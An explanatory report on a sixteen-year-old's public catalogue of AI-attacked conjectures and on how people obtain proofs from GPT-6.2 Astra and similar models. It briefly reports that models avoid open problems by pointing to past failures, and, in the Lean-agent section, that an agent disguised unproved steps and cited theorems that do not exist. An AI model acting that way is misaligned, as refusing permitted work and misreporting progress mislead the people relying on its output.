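# Cinna Davis and the use of GPT-6.2 Astra to attack open mathematical conjectures

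## What is reported about Cinna Davis

Cinna Davis is a sixteen-year-old who works through open mathematical conjectures with GPT-6.2 Astra, an artificial intelligence (AI) model from OpenAI, and lists the results in a public catalogue. A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has proved or disproved. What is known of this work comes from *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, a November 2026 essay by the Substack writer therandomarchivist. The writer reports that Davis has been "systematically attacking" conjectures and that on November 26 the catalogue held 168 entries, including proofs, counterexamples and partial solutions. Lean, a program that checks proofs, had verified the stated results of 87 entries. Another 38 were partially formalized, meaning that only parts of the result were in a form that Lean can check.

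The essay is humorous, and it is the only known account of Davis's work. It is mainly about the speed of AI mathematics in general. Alongside Davis, therandomarchivist mentions nine papers that OpenAI released on November 24, six from a Google research agent the next day, and a seventy-page paper credited to Anthropic's model Claude, with about 73,000 lines of Lean code. Three sentences report plainly on Davis, and the rest is comedy. One joke has the computer solving another dozen problems while its owner sleeps, but this is not evidence that Davis leaves the model running overnight. The counts are exact and dated and appear to be copied from the catalogue, though nobody has published a check of them. The essay does not name any of the conjectures, so individual entries cannot be described. It also omits the number Davis attempted, the prompts, the cost and the date the work began.

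### Conjectures, proofs and counterexamples

Many conjectures start as a pattern. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives 41, 43 and 47 when n is 0, 1 and 2. These numbers are all prime, meaning that each is divisible only by 1 and itself. The formula gives primes for the first forty values of n, so someone might well conjecture that it does so for every whole number. Forty successes make the conjecture more believable but cannot prove it, because it covers infinitely many cases.

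A proof covers all the cases at once, through a chain of logical steps from accepted starting points to the statement. For the same formula, a short proof shows that the answer is never even. The part n² + n equals n × (n + 1), the product of two neighbouring whole numbers. One of them must be even, so their product is even, and adding 41 makes the result odd. This argument doesn't depend on the value of n, so it holds for every n.

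A counterexample is a single case in which a general statement fails, and one is enough to disprove it. When n is 40, the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41 and not prime. The conjecture about primes is therefore false, even though it held in forty other cases.

Published conjectures fail in the same way, but they involve harder objects. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves 15 mathematical conjectures in 3 days* (2026) describes LuminaBench, an independent project that uses the same model as Davis and has no known link to Davis. One conjecture that LuminaBench took up gives a formula for the diameter of certain networks. The diameter is the number of steps in the shortest route between the two points that are farthest apart. GPT-6.2 Astra proved that the formula fails for every n from 28 upward. In one documented case, the formula gives a diameter of 1,434, but the proof shows that the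 true diameter is at most 1,260.

A partial solution to a conjecture is a proved result that decides some cases or improves on what mathematicians knew without deciding the whole conjecture. One example comes from the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a question about turning a thin needle in as little space as possible. Mathematicians had proved it in up to three dimensions before OpenAI announced a proof for any number of dimensions on October 26, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The three-dimensional proof was complete for the cases it covered but only partially solved the full conjecture.

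### Lean and formalization

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that checks every logical step of a proof written in it. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a proof either compiles or does not, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. This matters for work like Davis's because a language model can produce a long argument that looks right but contains a mistake.

Before Lean can check anything, a person or a model has to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean code, which mathematicians call formalization. The statement and the proof are separate pieces of code, so a statement can be written without a proof. *Formal Conjectures* is a public collection of open conjectures that people have stated in Lean. Its maintainers hope, among other things, that formalizing the conjectures will help clarify exactly what they mean.

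"Partially formalized" could therefore describe quite different amounts of progress. One entry might have a statement in Lean and no proof. In another, Lean might have accepted every step except one that the author took from an older paper. The second is much closer to a verified result, but in both cases Lean has not accepted a complete proof, and a mistake in the missing part could invalidate the whole argument. therandomarchivist gives only the total of 38.

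### What the counts mean

The two groups that the essay describes leave 43 entries over.

| Status on November 26, 2026 | Entries | Share of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated result verified in Lean | 87 | 52% |
| Partially formalized | 38 | 23% |
| No formalization mentioned | 43 | 26% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The figure of 43 comes from subtraction, and the essay does not explain it. These entries may be recent. Some may belong to areas of mathematics where formalization is slow because Lean's main library, mathlib, still lacks the necessary definitions, a gap that the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* hope their collection will expose. Together with the partially formalized entries, they bring the number without a reported complete Lean proof to 81, or 48% of the catalogue. Confirming that those 81 are correct requires someone to read the arguments carefully, and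 the essay does not mention anyone who has done so.

The 87 verified entries are better supported, but they do not necessarily amount to 87 settled conjectures, because Lean has verified only the result stated in each entry. Suppose an entry addressed the conjecture that n² + n + 41 is prime for every non-negative integer n, but its stated result covered only n from 0 to 39. Lean would accept a proof of that result, and the entry would count as verified, even though the conjecture is false.

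The catalogue includes partial solutions as well as proofs and counterexamples, but therandomarchivist does not report how many of the 87 verified entries fall into each category. The published figures alone are consistent with any number of partial solutions from none to all 87, though neither extreme seems likely. Several entries might also settle different cases of the same conjecture, so even a count of complete results could overstate the number of questions closed.

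An entry that claims to prove a whole conjecture can still fall short. Mathematicians must confirm that the statement Lean checked matches the one the conjecture's author published, even when Lean accepts the proof, SiliconANGLE notes. The result may also already be known. Another project from the same week shows how much sorting out such cases can matter. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set AI agents to work on mathematical problems, opened on November 26 and had recorded 2,616 reported solutions by November 30, according to IBTimes UK's *Teenager Builds AI Maths Platform Between Classes* (2026). The site has separate labels for submissions that need further examination, findings that were already established and questions that were formulated incorrectly. Whether Davis's catalogue has similar labels is not known. The two projects are easy to confuse because a teenager also built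 Left to Solve, and it opened on the date of the catalogue count. Its founder is a different person, an eighteen-year-old engineering student.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, together with GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday use. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as OpenAI's frontier model for customers' hardest projects. Access does not require a post at a university or laboratory. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that ordinary Plus subscribers could use it from the first day through ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex. Developers who connect their own software pay $8 per million tokens (units of text) sent to the model and $40 per million it generates. At that rate, generating half a million tokens in one attempt would cost about $20. OpenAI also rates the model's hacking ability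 as "Critical" under its risk framework, and Rojas reports that the company launched it with tighter safeguards for that reason.

GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two strongest public models of the month by general measures. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, placed it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. But when Hong tried both models on tasks from Epoch's own work, neither met the standard the group expects of an employee. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of commercially valuable work but judged it bad at software engineering.

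Mathematics is one of the stronger areas of this family of models. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability. Faisal (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes* that the new model completed 49 of 56 research-level tasks that involved turning published mathematics into Lean code, one more than either GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Fable 5.2. One model could therefore supply both the argument and the Lean code for an entry in a catalogue like Davis's, though there is no record of whether Davis works that way.

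If Davis produced all 168 entries in the catalogue with GPT-6.2 Astra between its public release on November 17 and November 26, the pace was nearly nineteen a day. That is fast but hard to rule out, since LuminaBench reported 15 solved problems in three days with the same model, and Left to Solve collected far more with hundreds of agents running at once. Davis may instead have begun earlier with an older model and switched to GPT-6.2 Astra when it appeared. GPT-6 Astra began to reach users on September 3, and a start on that day would lower the average to two entries a day. The essay's wording is consistent with both accounts, so the 168 entries should not be used to measure what GPT-6.2 Astra can do in nine days.

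The number of attempts would be a better guide to the model's ability than the number of entries, because 168 results would be stronger evidence if Davis tried 200 conjectures than if Davis tried 5,000. Success rates on hard problems can be very low. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of 68 open problems that Bloom had picked for their interest and difficulty. Easier conjectures would give a higher rate, so Davis's success rate would depend heavily on which ones Davis chose.

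## Choosing which conjectures to attempt

therandomarchivist does not say where Davis finds conjectures. Anyone looking for one can choose from several free collections, which together hold thousands of open problems. Specialists have studied some of these for decades, while others may never have had a serious attempt from anyone but the person who proposed them.

### Public collections

The best-known collection is erdosproblems.com. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of mathematical questions, and in 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on the site. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) put the total at 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved. Some of the problems are central to their fields. Many others attracted little attention and turned out to need only modest effort to solve.

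The wording of an old problem can also be unclear. Problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI system settled part of the problem for two of those meanings, while the question remains open for a third.

Every problem in *Formal Conjectures*, the Google DeepMind collection, already has a Lean statement, so whoever wrote the statement had to settle on one meaning. The collection now holds 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. The rest are solved problems and simpler statements that help to test the definitions. More than half of the collection is number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. Reviewers with expertise in both Lean and the subject check each addition, but contributors have so far still had to correct 291 statements that did not express the intended problem.

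More obscure conjectures appear in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of number sequences with notes on their properties. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) examined 492 of these conjectures. For 47% of them, the sequence's entry gave no links or references, which suggests that few people had studied the sequence. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of the 492. The conjectures are usually clear, because most involve only whole numbers and elementary operations.

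Newer conjectures are scattered through research papers. The OpenConjecture dataset (dlscience, 2026) collects them from recent uploads to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals review them. Its developers report that the first release contained 890 conjectures from about six weeks of papers. An AI model rated how interesting and how tractable each one was, but the developers, who are not experts in the fields concerned, advise scepticism about the ratings.

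Computers can generate conjectures too. Written on the Wall II is a list of conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A program called Graffiti.pc produced them by looking for numerical relationships that held in all its stored examples, so a counterexample may exist among graphs it never examined. The statements also need checking. *h1* (2026), a paper by the developers of a theorem-proving system, reports that they proved two conjectures from this list only after the statements were corrected.

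### Famous or neglected conjectures

The mathematician Terence Tao has argued that AI suits the "long tail" of mathematics, the very large number of problems that hardly anyone has worked on. Tao discussed the idea with OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, in a March conversation summarized by OpenAI (2026). Mathematicians' time is scarce, and an expert with a few months to spend will usually choose a problem that other people care about, so an obscure one can stay open for decades without being very hard. A model can try hundreds of obscure problems for a few dollars each, and the effort may be worthwhile even if most attempts fail.

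The history of the Erdős problems supports this. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the problems AI solved had been forgotten until the website revived interest in them, and that their solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. One of the important exceptions is the unit distance conjecture, which was famous in its field and the subject of many papers before an OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026.

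The long tail may not last, however. By September Tao was warning that good open problems could become scarce because people were mining them "in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a large AI effort to solve it first. Difficult problems are also being solved quickly. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 unsolved Erdős problems that Bloom picked in August, according to the Adamczewski and Bloom benchmark page. Someone in Davis's position therefore has to check, shortly before starting on a conjecture, that it is still open. Recent papers help because they supply new conjectures every week.

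### Conjectures that are already in Lean

Starting from an existing Lean statement saves work. It also makes a result easier to trust, because the person claiming the proof did not write the statement. When a mathematician announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials, a formal proof using the existing statement in *Formal Conjectures* confirmed it.

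The collection has drawbacks. Google DeepMind regularly runs its own proving system, AlphaProof, on it, so conjectures that are still open may have survived several machine attempts. It also contains incorrect statements. Adamczewski expects these to be easier to resolve than correct ones, so a solver who works quickly through a long list may resolve a disproportionate number of them.

A ready-made statement also does not guarantee that the proof will be easy to formalize. The proof that settled the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. According to Epoch AI, the proof used a deep result that was not yet in Lean's library, so the formalization had to derive it from first principles. A solver who wants a verified entry would do better to choose a conjecture whose likely proof uses mathematics already in the library.

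### Conjectures that one example could settle

A single checkable example would disprove some conjectures, so a model can search for one as well as try to write a proof. For example, Erdős problem 364 is the conjecture that no three consecutive whole numbers are all "powerful". A number is powerful if each of its prime factors appears at least twice, so 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 9 (3 × 3) are powerful, but 10 (2 × 5) is not. Three consecutive powerful numbers would disprove the conjecture, and a short program could check them.

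Problem 406 is different because finding one more example would not disprove it. The conjecture is that only finitely many powers of 2 contain just the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 3. The number 4 is one of them, because it is 11 in base 3. If another were found, the full list could still be finite, so a disproof would need a general argument that there are infinitely many.

Some conjectures cannot be disproved by a single counterexample, even though they look as if they could be. Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest member can be. The conjecture is that there is a fixed positive number c such that the largest member of every such set of n numbers is at least c × 2ⁿ.

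The largest member of {3, 5, 6, 7} is 7 and 2⁴ is 16, so the ratio is about 0.44. This rules out any c above 0.44 but leaves smaller values possible, and any other single set likewise rules out only values above its own ratio. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that sets exist with arbitrarily small ratios. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the smallest ratio known before that was about 0.22.

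Searching for a counterexample cannot succeed if the conjecture is true. Epoch AI's collection FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems whose solution must be a checkable object, and Adamczewski notes that Epoch expects 10–40% of them to have no such solution. A person who lets the model attempt both a proof and a disproof can get a result whether the conjecture is true or false.

### Measured success rates

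Two Epoch benchmarks show how much the choice of conjectures matters, because Epoch ran some of the same models on both.

The harder one is FrontierMath Erdős, which uses Bloom's 68 problems. Bloom chose only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a complete Lean proof or disproof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for $218 and the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

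GPT-6 Astra's disproof of problem 1 came from the same run but does not count towards the score. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch metered its spending at a cheaper model's rates and the attempts exceeded the intended limit. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the disproof cost $405 at the correct prices. Their paper appeared before GPT-6.2 Astra, the model Davis uses, so it does not include scores for that model.

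OEIS Open consists of 492 little-studied conjectures about number sequences. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them, or 30%, and GPT-5.5 resolved 26%. Adamczewski gave newer models up to $200 each on a random subset of 100. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 43, but neither solved any of Bloom's 68 problems, even with a larger budget. Most of that difference must come from the conjectures, since both tests used the same models and required Lean proofs.

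The rate on OEIS Open would probably be lower for conjectures picked at random from the encyclopedia. The researchers who assembled the set started with 2,649 and used Google's Gemini model to select about 500 that were interesting, not famous and good candidates for automated proof.

OpenAI supplied a third figure on October 6, when it released 722 papers from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the papers report solutions or significant progress in 372 groups of results. The commentator thezvi (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt and that solutions took about three hours of computing on average. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers soon afterwards.

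Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a rough success rate of about 9%. Some of the 372 groups report progress without a full solution, which inflates the rate. But OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved lesser problems that the count leaves out. OpenAI did not say which problems the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

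### How many attempts 168 results would take

Dividing the catalogue's 168 entries by each success rate gives the number of attempts a person would need on conjectures of that kind. Multiplying that number by the spending limit gives the most those attempts could cost.

| Test | Success rate | Attempts for 168 results | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra, $300 limit | 2 of 68 (3%) | about 5,700 | $1.7 million |
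| OpenAI's October release | 372 of about 4,000 (9%) | about 1,800 | not published |
| OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8, $50 limit | 147 of 492 (30%) | about 560 | $28,000 |
| OEIS Open subset, Claude Fable 5, $200 limit | 44 of 100 (44%) | about 380 | $76,000 |

It is very unlikely that one person paid for 5,700 attempts at $300 each. A few hundred attempts at obscure conjectures is much more plausible, and the cost could be well below the maximum because successful attempts often finish early. The conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved in OEIS Open cost an average of $10 each. The dollar figures also assume developers' prices, not a ChatGPT subscription.

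Easier conjectures would therefore explain much of the catalogue's size. Someone who wanted as many results as possible would also do better to spend a little on each of many conjectures than a lot on a few. Adamczewski found that the share of conjectures resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. Raising the limit from $50 to $200 would increase the expected number of results on the full set from 147 to about 216, or about one and a half times as many results for four times the budget.

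Attempting related conjectures can save further effort, because an idea that works on one may work on others. Four of the five newest results from the LuminaBench project that Radar Digital describes come from two numbered lists of conjectures in the same area. It is not known whether Davis works through lists in this way.

Partial solutions would also raise the count. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size that is a multiple of four. *Formal Conjectures* gives 668 as the smallest size for which nobody knows the answer. Finding one of that size would be a new result and could reasonably earn an entry in a catalogue, though infinitely many sizes would remain.

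In an earlier Google DeepMind project, the number of results depended on how they were counted. The system attempted all 353 statements from the Erdős problems that were then in *Formal Conjectures* and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. The other three involved a variant of the problem, only some of its parts, or a disputed reading of it.

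Both Epoch tests also counted only complete Lean proofs. Davis's entries do not all need one, and 81 of the 168 are not reported to have one. The 87 verified entries alone would have taken about 3,000 attempts at the FrontierMath Erdős rate, or about 290 at Claude Opus 4.8's rate on OEIS Open.

GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than all the models in the table, except perhaps OpenAI's unreleased one, and may well have a higher success rate. Its predecessor was the only one of five models to solve any of Bloom's problems. A better model may help less on easier conjectures. When Adamczewski compared two generations of models on the OEIS subset, the newer ones led by only a few percentage points.

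### The missing count of failures

A list of successes alone is not enough to test any combination of these explanations. As Tao said in a 2026 lecture quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Public reports of AI mathematics usually omit the number of attempts, as the LuminaBench report does. When OpenAI announced results on ten major problems in August, its researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried others without success, but the post that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* does not give the number.

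Epoch's further experiments with GPT-6 Astra show that the cost of successful attempts alone can be misleading. After the benchmark run, Epoch retried Bloom's problems with larger budgets and different settings. Across all its attempts, the model solved five of the 68. The cheapest successful attempt at each of the five cost $1,586 in total, or about $300 per problem, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

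GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts but problem 548 in only one of three. A catalogue would list both as solved, so a reader could not tell which result the model produces reliably and which took some luck.

In January 2026 Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven published a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, including the failures. The success rate was 1–2%, and most of the successes were on easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026). The models of that time were much weaker, so the figure is a poor guide to GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate, but a similar record would answer the main question about Davis's catalogue. It would need to list every conjecture that Davis tried, the number of attempts at each and the model used. Choosing the conjectures before seeing any results would make the record more useful, because nobody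 could later drop the ones that failed.

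## Getting a proof or a counterexample from the model

The November essay doesn't include Davis's prompts, but other people have published their prompts, chats and drafts for the same kind of work, mostly with older models. Their attempts followed similar steps, but the amount of human work between the first prompt and the finished proof varied widely.

### The steps of one attempt

Erdős problem 125 is a good example because it needs only whole numbers. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 form contains only the digits 0 and 1, and let B be the corresponding set for base 4. A begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and B begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16. The problem asks whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B make up a positive share of all whole numbers. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus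 settled the question, which had been open since 1996.

An attempt starts with an unambiguous statement, and "a positive share" is still vague. As N grows, the fraction of numbers below N that are sums may approach a limit, called the natural density, or it may keep rising and falling. The lower density is the lowest level that the fraction keeps coming back towards, and it exists in both cases. AlphaProof Nexus first solved a version that used natural density. The team then changed the statement to lower density, and the system solved that too.

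The prompt should also leave the answer open. For problem 125, the Lean file had a blank where the system entered "True" or "False" before proving its choice. In a chat, the user can ask for a complete proof or disproof and tell the model to label anything less as a partial solution. Partial solutions can be valuable. Mathematicians conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes are only 2 apart, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best of 240.

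Next the model reasons about the problem, often running code to test ideas. In problem 125, the largest member of A below 243 is 121 and the largest member of B below 256 is 85, which add up to 206. The next members are 243 and 256, so no number from 207 to 242 is a sum. A short program would find this gap, and longer gaps wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. The gaps do not settle the question, but they suggest that the answer is no and where to look for a proof. The system's proof uses the closeness of these powers to show that the lower density is zero.

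Code can be even more useful in a search for a counterexample. One problem on a list by the mathematician Ben Green is whether two classes of functions are always the same. Tsoukalas and colleagues used numerical calculations to find a candidate counterexample in a very small setting, arithmetic that wraps around after three. Such calculations round numbers off, so the candidate still needed a proof. The team then stated in Lean that the candidate disproved the conjecture, and AlphaProof Nexus proved the statement.

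Once the model has produced an argument, the user or another model has to challenge it. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the company passed answers back and forth between an internal model and ChatGPT to check and tidy its entries to First Proof, a challenge made up of research-level problems. For some problems, people then picked the best of a few attempts.

If a fault is hard to fix, the user can start again or return to an earlier point and try a different route. The same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time, so restarting is worthwhile even without a new idea. Long attempts also need notes, because a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of the work when it reaches that limit.

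What remains is to write the proof so that other people can follow it. This can take more expertise than obtaining it did.

### A single prompt

Liam Price was 23 and had no advanced mathematical training when he obtained a proof of Erdős problem 1196 in April 2026. The problem concerns "primitive" sets, in which no number divides another, such as {4, 6, 9}. Each number a in the set adds 1/(a × ln a) to the set's score, where ln is the natural logarithm, so {4, 6, 9} scores about 0.32. Erdős conjectured that the highest possible score falls towards 1 as the numbers in the set grow.

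Price, who did not know the problem's history, gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro in one prompt. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Price recalls getting "what looked like a right solution" and sending it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge. Barreto realised that the solution was special and alerted experts. Everyone who had worked on the problem before had begun with the same standard moves. The model instead used a formula well known in related areas, which nobody had applied to this type of question.

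The Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman, who had tried to prove the conjecture, called the raw proof "quite poor" and said that an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao then shortened it. Price needed almost no mathematics to write the prompt, but it took an undergraduate and two specialists to turn the output into a readable proof. Price and Barreto had already been giving other Erdős problems to ChatGPT since late 2025, at first choosing them at random.

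OpenAI used a much more elaborate prompt to prove the cycle double cover conjecture with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the conjecture, almost any graph has a collection of loops that together use every line exactly twice. For example, in a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, the loops around the faces use each of the six edges twice. The conjecture excludes graphs in which a single line is the only connection between two parts, since no loop can cross that line and get back.

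Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes the prompt, which OpenAI released. It told the model to share the work among up to 64 parallel agents, to spend at least eight hours on the problem before giving up, and not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said most of the prompt was there to make the model put in enough effort. Many mathematicians have found that models try to avoid open problems by pointing to people's failed attempts.

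OpenAI's staff chose the problem, wrote the instructions and supplied the computing power. The prompt is easy to copy, but one success does not show how much its encouragement mattered. Testing that would take repeated runs with and without the encouragement.

A better model may matter more than a better prompt. Edgar Dobriban, a statistics professor at the University of Pennsylvania, used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to disprove a conjecture about the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Scientists use it when they run thousands of tests at once, for example to look for genes linked to a disease. It should keep the average share of false alarms among the reported findings at or below a chosen level. Benjamini and Hochberg proved it does so for independent data. Statisticians assumed it also works for correlated data with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution when the tests look for deviations in both directions,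 but nobody had proved it.

The model constructed a case in which the target is 0.1 and the true figure is 0.104. This disproves the conjecture, though the difference matters little in practice. The model took about 90 minutes, whereas GPT-5.5 had found nothing in roughly 20 hours with several agents, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes*. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that problems an older model failed to solve are worth retrying when a new model comes out.

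Dobriban knew which question mattered and could judge whether the construction answered it. He also confirmed the result with simulations and published the code and the chat. A careless check could have missed the effect, because random variation could hide a difference of 0.004 in 10,000 simulated studies, though 100,000 would normally reveal it.

### A conversation with a human critic

*Early Evidence of Vibe-Proving with Consumer LLMs* (Verbeken, Vagenende et al., 2026) describes a slower way of working. Using ChatGPT-5.2 on an ordinary subscription, the Brussels team needed seven chats and four drafts to settle a 2024 conjecture by Ran and Teng. The conjecture is about tables of probabilities for moving between four states in a cycle. Each table has eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how the system behaves over time. The conjecture specifies exactly which non-real eigenvalues,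 those involving the square root of −1, can occur.

A proof of the conjecture needs two separate arguments, one showing that no eigenvalue lies outside the proposed region and the other showing that every value in the region, including its boundary, occurs as an eigenvalue. A draft with only one of these arguments can look complete to an inexperienced reader.

The team repeatedly generated an argument, refereed it and repaired its faults. The model was most useful for finding an overall route to the proof, while human experts remained essential for completing the steps on which the proof's correctness depended. VUB's announcement, *ChatGPT can autonomously provide mathematical proofs*, credits ChatGPT with solving the problem independently. The paper is more cautious, and it is the better source because it analyses the chats and drafts.

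SciTechDaily's *For the first time ChatGPT has solved an unproven math problem* quotes Andres Algaba, a member of the team, as saying that models can speed up the writing of candidate proofs but that "the bottleneck then becomes human verification". This is a serious limit for someone building a long catalogue, because a model can write several drafts in a day but a person still has to read each one closely.

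The person can also supply the plan. *Bang–bang representation of 3×3 embeddable stochastic matrices* (2026), a paper on a different question about tables of probabilities, describes its use of AI in detail. Its author used GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex through a Plus account, and began by giving the model a report with the relevant ideas and an overall strategy. ChatGPT helped solve the resulting equations and found a three-parameter family of critical cases. Codex explored that family numerically to see which condition appeared to still work in the unresolved part. ChatGPT then proved that it did, and the author and the model simplified the proof over several rounds.

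This author contributed far more mathematics than Price did, and the model did more of the calculation than the planning. Someone without a strategy could still ask the model for one, but would find it harder to judge whether it was promising.

### An agent that writes and revises Lean code

Lean can do part of the critic's job. AlphaProof Nexus starts from a Lean file that states the conjecture and contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Markers in the file show which parts the agent may change, and a separate check confirms that the agent has not altered the problem.

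The basic agent is a loop in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file and Lean tries to compile it. If that fails, the model uses the error message to guide its next edit. When a session ends with a "sorry" still in the file, the agent adds a note about what it has learned, and the next session starts from there. Several agents can work on the same problem without sharing anything. An attempt succeeds when the file compiles with no "sorry" left.

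The full system adds AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's specialised theorem prover, and a collection of partial proofs that the agents share. Agents can send individual gaps in a proof to AlphaProof, which may prove a proposed step, disprove it or fail. A cheaper model ranks the partial proofs so that later sessions can build on the more promising ones. In one session on problem 125, AlphaProof could not prove a large step about the density of the sums. The agent split it into smaller claims, including one about powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide and another about the gaps near them. AlphaProof then proved everything that remained.

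Tsoukalas and colleagues later tested the basic agent on the nine Erdős statements that the full system had solved, and it proved all nine. The basic agent cost two to five times as much as the full system on problems 125 and 138, two of the harder ones, but only about half as much on the others in the published cost comparison. An individual could therefore achieve a lot with a simple loop and a strong model. The model has to be strong because the same loop with smaller models solved none of the nine.

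The basic agent's score of nine out of nine is less impressive than it sounds. The agent had 100 separate attempts at each statement and needed only one success, and the team tested it only on statements that the full system had already solved.

A user should check for two faults that appeared in the failed attempts. The agent often reduced a problem to one unproved step that restated the conjecture in slightly different words, even when told not to. In other cases, it described an unproved step as a known theorem, but the researchers found that no such theorem existed. Either fault could pass for progress in an ordinary written proof, but in Lean the remaining "sorry" shows that a step is unproved.

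People chose the collection of problems, supplied the Lean statements and confirmed after each success that the statement expressed the original conjecture. They did not provide the ideas for the nine proofs. Someone with a ChatGPT subscription could set up a similar loop in Codex, where GPT-6.2 Astra can edit a Lean file, compile it and respond to the errors.

### What a sixteen-year-old would need to know

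Starting an attempt takes little more than copying a problem accurately and asking for a proof or a disproof. Price's case shows that this can be enough to produce an important argument. A sixteen-year-old could also test small cases with a program the model writes and check a numerical counterexample, such as n = 40 for the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime.

Judging a written proof is much harder. The reader has to know what each term means, confirm that every cited theorem exists and applies, and notice missing cases. For a specialised conjecture this may require university mathematics, so a younger person would need either an expert reader or a complete Lean proof.

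With Lean, the user can skip much of that reading but still has to understand the statement. The order of "for every" and "there is" can change a problem completely. In Erdős problem 1, one positive number c has to work for every set. Reversing the order makes the problem trivial, because each set can have its own c, namely the set's own ratio. A model could prove the reversed version in Lean, and a user who missed the change would wrongly record the conjecture as proved.

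The user also needs to know when to ask for help. Price did not recognise the proof's importance, but he sent it to someone who did and posted it on a website that specialists read.

### Plans, prices and usage limits

The Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans have included GPT-6.2 Astra since its launch, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026). At companies and educational institutions, an administrator has to switch it on first. Pro costs $100, $200 or $500 a month, depending on the tier, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

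The most detailed published limits are for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* gave these figures in September:

| Plan | Estimated messages per five hours in Codex or Work | Messages per week in Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Plus | 5–45 | not included |
| Pro, $100 a month | 25–225 | 50, shared with an older model |
| Pro, $200 a month | 100–900 | 200 |

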